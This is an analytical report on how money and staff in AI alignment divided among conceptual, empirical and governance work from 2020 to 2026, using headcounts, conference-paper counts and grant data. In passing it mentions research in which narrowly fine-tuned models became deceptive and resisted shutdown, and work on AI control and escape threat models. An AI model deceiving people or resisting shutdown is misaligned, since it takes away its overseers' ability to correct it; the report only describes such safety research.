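# How money and staff in AI alignment divided among conceptual, empirical and governance work, 2020–2026

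## What are conceptual, empirical and governance work, and what is a share of them?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, security, and the laws and institutions around AI. People in the field do roughly three kinds of work. Conceptual researchers use argument, definition and proof to work out what alignment requires. Empirical researchers run experiments on trained models. Governance workers study, draft and argue for rules for how companies build and release AI.

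People disagree about how much of each the field needs. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), adamShimi argued that it needs both, because with theory alone nobody could turn the theory into working systems in time, and with experiments alone engineers would have no principled idea of what to be careful about. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith reports meeting people who think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant.

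The answer depends partly on how much time is left before transformative AI exists. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* uses "transformative" only for progress that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. "Timelines" are estimates of when such AI will exist, given as a single year or as a spread of probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) notes that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, though the funder thought there might still be time for it.

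### Three kinds of work, with a project for each

A theorem about idealised agents is a good example of conceptual research. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a system that is good at many multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings.

The world in the proof consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each other state. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal of a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is small.

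An outsider can estimate one of the world's probabilities, such as the chance that pushing a door opens it, just by watching the agent. The outsider sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then see the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or press button B and then see it open more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the option more likely to succeed. If the door opens 70% of the time, the agent presses B when *k* is 50 and A when *k* is 90, switching near 70. The outsider can therefore estimate the probability from the *k* at which the agent switches buttons, and more pushes make the estimate more accurate.

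*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that act partly at random. A randomising agent presses each button with some probability, so the proof has to show that the agent is still more likely to press the right one. This holds when the better branch's chance of success exceeds one half by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)). For an agent within 10% of the optimum (δ = 0.1), that means a chance above about 56%. The work consists of definitions and proofs, with no experiment.

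Agent foundations is the branch of conceptual research that seeks a mathematical account of agents, goals and decisions without reference to any particular AI system. One of its open problems, described in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that a real agent is physically part of the world it has to model, while textbook theories treat the agent as separate from that world. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant, since the powerful agents being studied do not exist yet.

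Conceptual research also includes work without mathematics, such as arguments about how AI could go wrong and proposals for training methods that nobody can try yet. Carlsmith calls work conceptual if other people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, because neither experiment nor formal checking can settle whether it is right. Theorems are hard to place under this definition. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, because people are good at checking proofs, yet lists efforts to formalise agency as conceptual. Both classifications seem right for a proof like the one above. Anyone competent can check the algebra, but no available test can settle whether a rule in a finite world is a good stand-in for a future AI system, so people have to judge that for themselves.

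One of Carlsmith's examples of empirical work is a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models further on insecure computer code, and the models became misaligned well beyond coding. According to Arb Research's December 2025 review of technical AI safety, this kind of narrow training can produce deception, resistance to shutdown, harmful advice and extremist sympathies, none of which the training rewarded directly. Another team can repeat such an experiment with a different model or different data to see whether the effect persists. Empirical work also includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness, methods of overseeing AI systems, and evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

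Research on the same subject can move between conceptual and empirical work. Using debate between AI systems to supervise them was a proposal on paper in 2018, and Carlsmith notes that more capable models have since made ideas about oversight and deception easier to test. Researchers can also move between the two categories or do both kinds of work, since the division classifies pieces of research. When a commenter asked where software experiments in search of new foundations for AI would fall, adamShimi answered that the experiments were applied research and the rest was conceptual.

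A standard definition of governance work comes from Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which describes the problem as devising norms, policies and institutions for the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. One example is drafting a rule that requires developers to report serious incidents. The drafter has to decide what counts as an incident, who receives the report, when it is due, and what happens to a company that fails to report. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving sought policy proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and implement. It listed incident reporting among the practices worth developing for AI companies, along with outside audits and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a specific precaution if its models reach a specific capability.

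One of the six subject areas in that call was strategic analysis and threat modelling, including research on timelines. Carlsmith counts identifying threat models as conceptual alignment research. An essay on how an AI system might escape control could therefore go in either category, depending on who classifies it.

### Field-building and the hard cases

Some money goes to field-building rather than directly to research. Field-building means training, events, offices and career grants that enlarge the field, and it supports all three kinds of work. Coefficient Giving, which calls it "capacity-building", has funded online courses, residential research programmes and bootcamps, and wants to support people going into technical research, policy, information security and the economics of AI. It says the line between capacity-building and direct work "can be fuzzy". Its capacity-building programme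 would be unlikely to fund an academic laboratory's general research, but might fund a mentorship scheme at the same laboratory, where the trainees would presumably do research.

Treating field-building as a fourth category makes sense because dividing it among the other three requires guessing what work its trainees will go on to do.

Three sorts of work are hard to place even with good information:

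- Theory about neural networks is mathematical in method but concerns the systems people actually train, and Arb Research files some of it under interpretability and some under theory.
- Evaluations are experiments on models, and so empirical by method, but Coefficient Giving listed them as an example of "technical AI governance" because regulators and companies base decisions on them.
- Technical work for regulators, which *Position* (2024) presents as a need of governing institutions, uses an engineer's methods for a policy purpose, and the UK AI Security Institute accordingly appears in both the technical and the non-technical tables of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

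Some people don't separate theory from experiment. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, omits the division on the grounds that many topics include both.

### Who pays

Philanthropic funders make grants from private wealth and donations. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. EA Funds, a smaller funder, has started a Transformative AI Fund, mainly for technical safety and governance, with field-building in a supporting role.

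AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams of their own and pay for some research elsewhere.

Governments fund alignment work through research agencies and specialised institutes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded Cifuentes's theorem, and the UK AI Security Institute employs researchers and gives grants.

### What a share measures

A share of the work is commonly measured in dollars committed, dollars paid, full-time equivalents or papers, and each of these units misses different things.

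A commitment is a promise of money, often for several years, and a disbursement is money that has been paid out. The two can fall in different calendar years. Open Philanthropy expected projects under its 2025 technical call to last between six months and two years, and Coefficient Giving typically gives new governance grantees one to two years of funding initially. General support grants fund whatever an organisation does, so if it runs experiments and also lobbies for legislation, nobody can divide the grant between the two without seeing the organisation's budget.

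A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the work of one person employed full time, so two half-time researchers make one. Counting FTEs avoids the problem of multi-year grants, but it requires identifying the staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its count for each organisation on what the author calls an intuitive guess, made after looking at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published output. This method can miss staff at large companies who work on safety only some of the time, as the author acknowledges.

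Papers are easier to count but harder to interpret, because a proof by one person and an experiment by twenty each count as one. In 2021, adamShimi observed that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research, so a count of conference papers from that period would miss nearly all of it. Paper counts also understate governance work, since much of its output is briefings and draft rules.

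The share of a field that each kind of work makes up can vary widely with the unit used to measure it. A hypothetical field has ten theorists and ten experimenters, who each earn $100,000 a year. The experimenters also need $3 million of compute, meaning time on the chips that train and run AI models. Their funder promises three years of money at the start, while the theorists' funder renews one year at a time. In the first year, the theorists write 6 papers and the experimenters write 18.

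| Measure in the first year | Theorists | Experimenters | Theorists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTEs) | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Dollars paid | $1 million | $4 million | 20% |
| Dollars committed | $1 million | $12 million | 8% |
| Papers | 6 | 18 | 25% |

All four percentages are correct. In the second year, the theorists' funder renews its grant and the experimenters' funder makes no new commitments, so the theorists' share of commitments rises from 8% to 100%, even though both groups work as before. Single-year figures for grant commitments can therefore mislead, particularly when one or two large grants dominate a small category.

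The gap between staff and spending is less of an accident, because experiments on models cost money that proofs do not. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered to cover salaries as well as fees for access to commercial models, cloud computing and data from human participants. A funder that wanted equal numbers of theorists and experimenters would still spend most of its budget on the experimenters. FTEs are therefore the better unit for measuring how many people work on a problem, and dollars for measuring what a funder has chosen to pay for.

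A category's share can also fall while the category grows. If the invented field expands to 15 theorists and 45 experimenters, the number of theorists rises from 10 to 15, but their share of staff falls from 50% to 25%. Similarly, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of staff in technical safety research as a whole doubled between 2022 and 2025, while their share of the field fell from three quarters to a little over half. A falling share is therefore poor evidence that anyone has left or lost funding, unless the absolute number is falling too.

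The choice of denominator can also lower a share when the field hasn't grown. Arb Research leaves policy out of its review, so a share calculated from it is a share of technical work only. In the original invented field, theorists are 10 of 20 staff, or 50%. Counting 20 existing governance workers as well lowers the theorists' share to 25%.

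## How are people and papers divided among the three?

Headcounts of people who work on AI safety come from individuals who list organisations and estimate the staff of each, because nobody keeps a register. Stephen McAleese has published two such counts. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 600 and 500.

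Neither headcount separates conceptual from empirical research. McAleese counts both as technical, and counts policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting as non-technical. But the labels McAleese gave individual organisations in 2025 allow a rough three-way division. About 45% of staff worked on governance, between 1% and 3% did conceptual research, and nearly everyone else did empirical work.

### The two headcounts

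In 2022, McAleese listed 21 technical organisations and research groups and 12 non-technical ones. McAleese estimated the number of researchers at each by reading staff pages, asking employees, counting the people who wrote safety publications and looking at LinkedIn. Another row, "Other", covered 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for alignment research, but worked at none of the listed places. They included independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes.

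The technical rows add up to 277 and the non-technical rows to 86, which McAleese rounded up to 300 and 100. The ranges are wide, at 99 to 558 and 41 to 203. McAleese added up the lower bounds of all the rows and then the upper bounds, so the extremes would be right only if every row were wrong in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but leaving out organisations can only lower the totals, and McAleese thought some were probably missing.

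Earlier guesses listed in the same post put technical staff at about 50 people in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. McAleese's figure of 277 is higher, possibly because the list of organisations was longer. The increase from 50 in 2020 to 277 in 2022 may therefore reflect a more thorough search as well as growth in the field.

McAleese considers the non-technical figure weaker than the technical one because it's less clear what belongs in it. One commenter argued that an early total of 93 people should be about 55, partly because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had only a few staff who focused on AI safety. McAleese lowered several estimates in response but kept the think tank's at 10 people.

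The 2025 lists are much longer, with about 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. The totals in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are slightly inconsistent. The technical rows add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three groups that had closed or stopped technical work, and McAleese uses both numbers in the text. The table's total row shows 645, apparently left over from a version that listed one organisation twice. For non-technical organisations, the table has 489 FTEs and the summary has 500. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, and the calculations below use 604 and 489.

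McAleese counted 40 FTEs on technical teams at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Two commenters thought these figures looked too low, and one believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that the count covers teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and that it could be too low because these companies had grown quickly. If developers employed 200 more empirical researchers than McAleese counted, governance work would have 38% of the field's staff instead of 45%.

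People at listed organisations also corrected their organisations' figures, some upward and some downward. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, while McAleese had listed 10. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had 25 FTEs on the non-technical list, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about transformative AI.

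The nearest thing to a full count for 2026 is a newspaper column that covers only AI developers. In that column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) judged that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### How much did governance work grow?

McAleese fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also puts growth at around 20% a year. For non-technical work, McAleese reports about 30% a year from a straight-line fit. (This is a strange way to describe a straight line, which adds the same number of people each year, so that its percentage growth keeps falling.)

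The headline figures are very different. Over three years, one rises from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, and the other rises from 100 to 500, or 71% a year.

Most of this disagreement comes from how McAleese reconstructs the past. The 2022 post assumed that each organisation grew steadily from almost nobody. The 2025 analysis uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years and gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Its chart shows about 50 technical FTEs in 2015, but a commenter who was in the field at the time guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

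Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions all went upward. For 2016, the older post estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers and the newer one more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding researchers who were already there, the 2025 count is probably too low by 50–100%. McAleese attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and to the change in how the model fills in past years. The second reason weakens the commenter's extrapolation, because the change in the model raises the estimates for earlier years without implying that anyone is missing from the 2025 count.

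The estimated split between technical and governance work depends heavily on the starting point. The table below shows three estimates for 2022, all calculated from McAleese's lists.

| Estimate | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as McAleese counted it then | 277 | 86 | 24% |
| 2022, plus organisations that the first list left out, at their 2025 size | about 420 | about 215 | 34% |
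| 2022, from the 2025 list, with every organisation at its 2025 size | 386 | 294 | 43% |
| 2025 | 604 | 489 | 45% |

The first row overstates the rise in governance because the 2022 list omitted the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. All three existed in 2022, and they have 48 FTEs between them on the 2025 list. The third row understates the rise because some organisations did grow. The Centre for the Governance of AI went from 10 to 40 FTEs, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, went from 4 to 20. The second row avoids both problems but probably still overstates the omitted organisations' 2022 staff. Governance work most likely rose from between a quarter and a third of the field to slightly under half.

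McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, and many may have no connection to AI safety, so the figures can't be used as a headcount. But growth this large suggests that governance has expanded faster than technical work.

Governments did much of the hiring. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs in 2025, 195 worked at organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later. Of those, 85 worked at three government bodies: the European AI Office (50), the policy side of the UK AI Security Institute (25) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10), so philanthropic grants can't explain that part of the increase.

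### Conceptual and empirical research within the technical count

McAleese gave each technical organisation a single label. The largest category is "misc technical AI safety research", with 190 of the 604 active FTEs. McAleese describes it as mostly empirical work that is hard to place elsewhere, but it includes at least 48 FTEs who arguably do field-building, at the training programme MATS, the Berkeley research centre Constellation and a London centre for safety researchers. Interpretability has 122 FTEs, evaluations 100, and the safety of large language models 82.

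The evaluations category is large enough that its classification changes the overall split. Counting all 100 of these FTEs as governance, because of what evaluations are used for, would give governance a 54% share.

The size of conceptual research depends on which groups are counted. The narrowest reasonable definition includes only the active groups that McAleese labelled "agent foundations". A wider one adds the Alignment Research Center, which McAleese labelled theoretical and which tries to formalise explanations of how neural networks behave. The widest also includes groups whose work is partly conceptual or hard to classify.

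| Boundary | Groups added (FTEs) | Total FTEs | Share of technical staff | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | Dovetail (5), CORAL (2), Orthogonal (1) | 8 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Plus other theory | Alignment Research Center (4) | 12 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Plus mixed groups | Timaeus (8), PIBBSS (5), ACS (5), Simplex (2), ARIA (1), Steven Byrnes (1) | 34 | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The widest boundary includes groups that arguably belong elsewhere. Timaeus studies how structures form inside a model during training, and Simplex studies the geometry of a model's internal representations. McAleese and Arb Research both classify this work as interpretability. PIBBSS and ACS are labelled "interdisciplinary". ARIA is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Steven Byrnes is an individual researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI.

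However, all three boundaries leave out conceptual researchers at organisations labelled as something else. For example, Arb Research names Jonathan Richens among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind. He co-wrote *General agents contain world models*, which contains the theorem about competent agents described earlier. McAleese's table puts all 30 of Google DeepMind's technical FTEs in the miscellaneous category, which is mostly empirical, even though Richens's paper is clearly conceptual research.

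Independent researchers are a bigger gap. The 2022 list had an "Other" row of 80 people, and McAleese gave John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how minds form abstract concepts, as an example of an independent researcher. The 2025 table has no such row, and it has separate entries for Byrnes and one other individual but none for Wentworth. Under the narrowest boundary, the category is so small that adding 20 independent theorists would raise its share of technical staff from 1.3% to 4.5%.

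Arb Research's review estimates staff by research agenda, which provides a cross-check. The eight agendas under its "Theory" heading that have figures total 14–73 FTEs, but there is no figure for agent foundations itself. The estimates for empirical agendas are far larger: 100–200 for reverse-engineering models, over 100 for testing their capabilities, and over 500 for what Arb Research calls iterative alignment. Iterative alignment is largely done by developers' teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training.

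These numbers don't convert exactly into a share, since a person can appear under several agendas. Taking the top of every theory range and the bottom of every other range gives a rough upper limit for theory of about 4% of the total, or 6% without iterative alignment. This is close to the 5.6% from McAleese's table under the widest boundary, though Arb Research draws its categories differently.

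### Did the conceptual share fall after 2022?

The 2022 list does not label research by kind, but only one of its organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is labelled agent foundations in 2025. MIRI has 10 of the 277 technical researchers, or 3.6%. Including the Alignment Research Center's 2 researchers raises the share to 4.3%, and also including the 2 at ACS raises it to 5.1%.

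Under the narrowest definition, the share fell from 3.6% to 1.3%. The uncertainty is large relative to such a small count. McAleese first put MIRI at 15, then lowered the estimate to 10 after readers commented. The stated range for MIRI is 5 to 20, or about 2% to 7% of the total.

This comparison also has the same problem as the governance comparison, because the lists changed. According to the founding dates in the 2025 table, CORAL and Dovetail already existed in 2022. Using that table for both years, agent foundations falls from 17 of 386 FTEs (4.4%) in 2022 to 8 of 604 (1.3%) in 2025.

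The whole drop in numbers comes from MIRI, which changed its mission and appears in the 2025 lists as an advocacy organisation. Without MIRI, agent foundations grew from 7 FTEs to 8, while the technical field grew by more than half. Counting the missing independent researchers probably wouldn't reverse the fall in the conceptual share, unless their number increased a lot. If 20 of them did conceptual research in both years, the share would still have fallen from about 11% to 4.5% on McAleese's original figures. A fall in the share therefore looks fairly likely.

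### Papers at the large machine-learning conferences

Counting papers is an alternative to guessing at staff numbers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

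The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5% in 2023 (101 of 6,619), 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
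| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Eight smaller subdomains, mostly empirical | 206 | 8.8% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |

These totals cover all eight years, but 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the table mostly reflects recent work. It provides little evidence on whether agent foundations grew or declined. Within empirical research, adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

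The model classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as hallucination is unclear. Each paper has only one subdomain, so a theoretical paper on training methods could be under alignment training. The set therefore probably contains more conceptual papers than the 27 in agent foundations.

Agent foundations has nearly the same share here, 1.2%, as in the narrowest headcount, but the two figures mostly cover different people, so neither confirms the other. For the 2026 conferences, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a known safety organisation or funder behind only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the difference. Most of the growth in papers came from researchers outside organisations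 that specialise in safety, and McAleese's lists would miss many of them. Since nearly all of the papers are empirical, a headcount that included their authors would probably have lower shares for both conceptual research and governance.

Governance has 45% of the staff but about 1% of the papers, because policy researchers have little reason to submit their briefings and draft rules to a machine-learning conference. The paper count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which its authors acknowledge are a large part of safety work. They recommend treating the count as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

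Counts of conference papers also miss some conceptual research. Arb Research lists ten outputs in agent foundations for the year to November 2025, and roughly half are forum posts. Even some empirical subjects barely appear at the conferences. Over eight years, the classifier found 9 papers on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to cause harm. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control in one year, including forum posts and preprints.

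Counting forum posts would have the opposite problem, because a few people write so many of them. McAleese modelled six months of the Alignment Forum with Lotka's law, in which the number of authors who write *X* posts is *C*/*Xⁿ*, where *C* is the number who write just one. With *C* at 80 and *n* at 2.3, the model gives about 16 authors with two posts and about 6 with three. Wentworth wrote far more than anyone else. A count of posts from that period would give conceptual research a much larger share than any headcount does, and that share would depend heavily on Wentworth's output.

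## How did Open Philanthropy divide its grants from 2020 to 2024?

Open Philanthropy's spending on AI peaked in 2021 and 2022, when experiments on models received the largest share. Conceptual research received around 2% of the AI budget in 2022. Governance grants then grew while technical grants shrank. By late 2024, about two thirds of the technical money recorded for that year had gone to evaluations.

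Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and Asana. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, estimates that Open Philanthropy had given about $2.8 billion since 2017, of which $336 million (12%) went to AI safety. The median AI safety grant was $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million because a few large grants made up much of the total.

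Some of those large grants also distort the annual totals. The 2021 total, for example, includes about $11 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI to spend over five years. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021 and found a rise of $9.3 million a year after inflation. But the totals were so scattered around the line that a slope this steep would appear about one time in nine even if there were no trend (p = 0.11).

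### The peak of 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was highest in 2021, at $81.7 million, according to one compilation. The compilation labels this money technical, but the figure is an annual total rather than a sum of grants sorted by type, so it may well include policy work.

The 2022 grants are easier to sort. Open Philanthropy's database lists 47 of them, totaling $72.3 million, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", its name for the AI budget. The table below sorts them by name and recipient.

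| Kind of work, 2022 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models, and organisations that mainly run them | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Forecasting and trends in AI | $15.6 million | 22% |
| Governance | $11.1 million | 15% |
| Field-building | $7.8 million | 11% |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.5 million | 2% |

Three entries account for more than half of the total. Open Philanthropy gave $14.5 million to a group of alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on trends in AI and their effects, and $10.7 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does empirical safety research.

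The Alignment Research Center is the clearest case of conceptual research in the list, though its 2% also covers the evaluations team it had at the time. The first row probably includes some conceptual work too, for instance in a $1.1 million grant for collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. No grant has "agent foundations" in its name, and the one with "theory" in its name paid for the training programme MATS, then called Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars.

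The governance share depends mostly on whether forecasting counts as governance. McAleese classifies forecasting as non-technical when counting people. Classifying the grants the same way raises governance from 15% to 37% of the 2022 budget, and half of that is a single grant to MIT.

Grant names also give little indication of what kind of work general support funded. This support made up about $20 million, or a third, of the 2022 money outside governance. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in general support, and Open Philanthropy describes the center's work as research, field-building and advocacy. Even a grant for a named project can be hard to divide between conceptual and empirical work. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan scalable oversight research* describes a $100,000 grant as support for one professor's "empirical and theoretical research".

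### The Barnes analysis

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes published *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, based on a few hours' work with Open Philanthropy's grants database. Barnes took the grants listed under AI, excluded those for policy, and assigned each of the rest a focus area, such as interpretability or evaluations. Most of these labels were based on the grant's name alone, and Barnes warned that there were definitely errors. Barnes then grouped the focus areas into five clusters: Empirical, Theory, Forecasting and Evaluating, Field-building, and Other.

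The database listed $28 million in technical grants for 2024 up to that point. About $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring models. Most of these grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. About $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and everything else. Scaling that up from ten months to twelve gives roughly Barnes's projection for the full year.

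| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million | −75% |

Over the two years, this is a fall of 82.6%.

Barnes also divided the grants into "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer now, and "investment", whose benefits come later. Barnes classed interpretability, control, robustness, value alignment and theory as direct work, and field-building, forecasting and evaluations as investment. Investment received most of the money. Barnes worried that the field would understand very well when dangerous systems emerge, but would not have prevented anyone from building them, and that no one would act on the warning.

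Someone who worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy replied to the post, agreeing with most of it but making two objections. The first was that the 2024 figure was not directly comparable with those for 2022 and 2023, because two months of 2024 remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. Barnes's projection accounts for the missing months but not the unlisted grants.

The other objection was that evaluations don't create new ways of making AI safe. The staff member accepted this. However, evaluations can show people what a model is capable of and how fast that is changing, which may persuade companies and governments to pay for safeguards they would otherwise skip. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* offers some support for this. It reports that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to measure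 whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. This shows that organizations able to add safeguards were looking at the results, but not that any of them added one because of the results.

This disagreement matters less than it might seem for the split between conceptual and empirical research. Counted by method, at least two thirds of the technical money on record for 2024 went to empirical work, and the big change since 2022 was a shift from other empirical research to evaluations.

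The 82.6% fall is less certain than it looks, partly because the 2022 baseline is unusually high. Barnes also almost certainly counted the MIT grant on AI trends as technical, since the 39 grants outside governance in the 2022 list add up to $61.2 million, within $1 million of Barnes's figure. Without that grant and the $14.5 million for deep learning projects, the baseline would be $34.4 million and the fall would be 69%.

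The 2024 figure is also too low. Open Philanthropy later put its technical commitments for that year at roughly $50 million, about half of it for benchmarks. The remaining $25 million or so would be 60% below Barnes's 2022 figure, but only 27% below the baseline without the two large entries. Technical grants other than evaluations very likely fell, but probably by much less than 80%.

Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy funds much of its technical field-building from a separate budget, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Barnes's figures therefore understate field-building. For example, Open Philanthropy used the capacity-building budget for a grant of about $2.3 million to ERA, which runs research fellowships on AI risk. But in 2022 it had paid for MATS, a similar programme, from the AI budget, with four grants totalling $5.1 million. Whether a training programme's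 funding counted as technical safety spending could therefore depend on which budget it came from.

### Why technical grants fell

Open Philanthropy has said that its technical spending in 2024 was too slow and it should have expanded earlier. It blames trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants.

The hiring problem was severe because so few people handled these grants. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed them, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy tried and failed to hire a senior technical researcher from outside to replace her, and Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024.

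Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants for a year or two. But when the team looked into what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. If the shortage was of grantmakers, good researchers went without money, and hiring more grantmakers would have helped more than if the shortage was of projects. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because researchers are less likely to prepare proposals for a funder that seldom answers them.

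Open Philanthropy was disappointed with its earlier grants and thinks it was too slow to notice that AI progress was raising the value of technical work. More capable models let researchers test specific predictions about dangerous behaviour and try countermeasures, so the funder expected the returns to keep growing. This reasoning supports experiments in particular, because a better language model doesn't make a theorem about idealised agents easier to test.

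### Governance grants

Governance grants grew while technical grants shrank, though it's hard to say how quickly they grew. The same compilation that gives the 2021 peak puts governance grants at only $0.4 million in 2018 and $1.5 million in 2020. They more than doubled to $3.6 million the following year, nearly tripled to $10.3 million the year after that, and reached $18.4 million in 2023. That would be a 46-fold increase from 2018 to 2023.

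The compilation covers many funders but does not specify which ones this series includes. The series' 2022 figure is close to the $11.1 million that Open Philanthropy alone gave to governance that year, so it probably includes few other funders, if any.

The 46-fold increase leaves out the largest governance grant of the period. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, three times the governance total for 2023. The grant is missing because 2019 falls between the two earliest years in the series. The later figures can't include it in instalments, because one year's instalment would be $11 million and the total for 2020 is $1.5 million.

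With $11 million added to each year, governance spending would be $12.5 million in 2020 and $29.4 million in 2023, so it would have grown 2.4 times instead of 12 times. This correction is rough, since other multi-year grants would need the same treatment, but the totals are closer to what governance organisations had available to spend.

Governance also gained on technical work between 2022 and 2023. It received about 15% of the AI budget in 2022, based on the grants recorded in each year. Its $18.4 million in 2023 was 30% of the combined total if Barnes's technical figure is right, or 43% if the compilation's figure of $24.6 million is right. Barnes's figure and the governance series add up to $61.8 million, a third more than the $46 million that McAleese found for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023, so some grants may be counted in both. A likely example is the $6.9 million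 that went to Epoch AI in April 2023, which could be classified as forecasting or governance.

Open Philanthropy's own definition of governance is broader than any of these. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers grants up to 2020, lists every grant that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for AI governance, including scholarships and career advice as well as policy research and training for governments. The table for 2022 lists scholarships and career grants under field-building.

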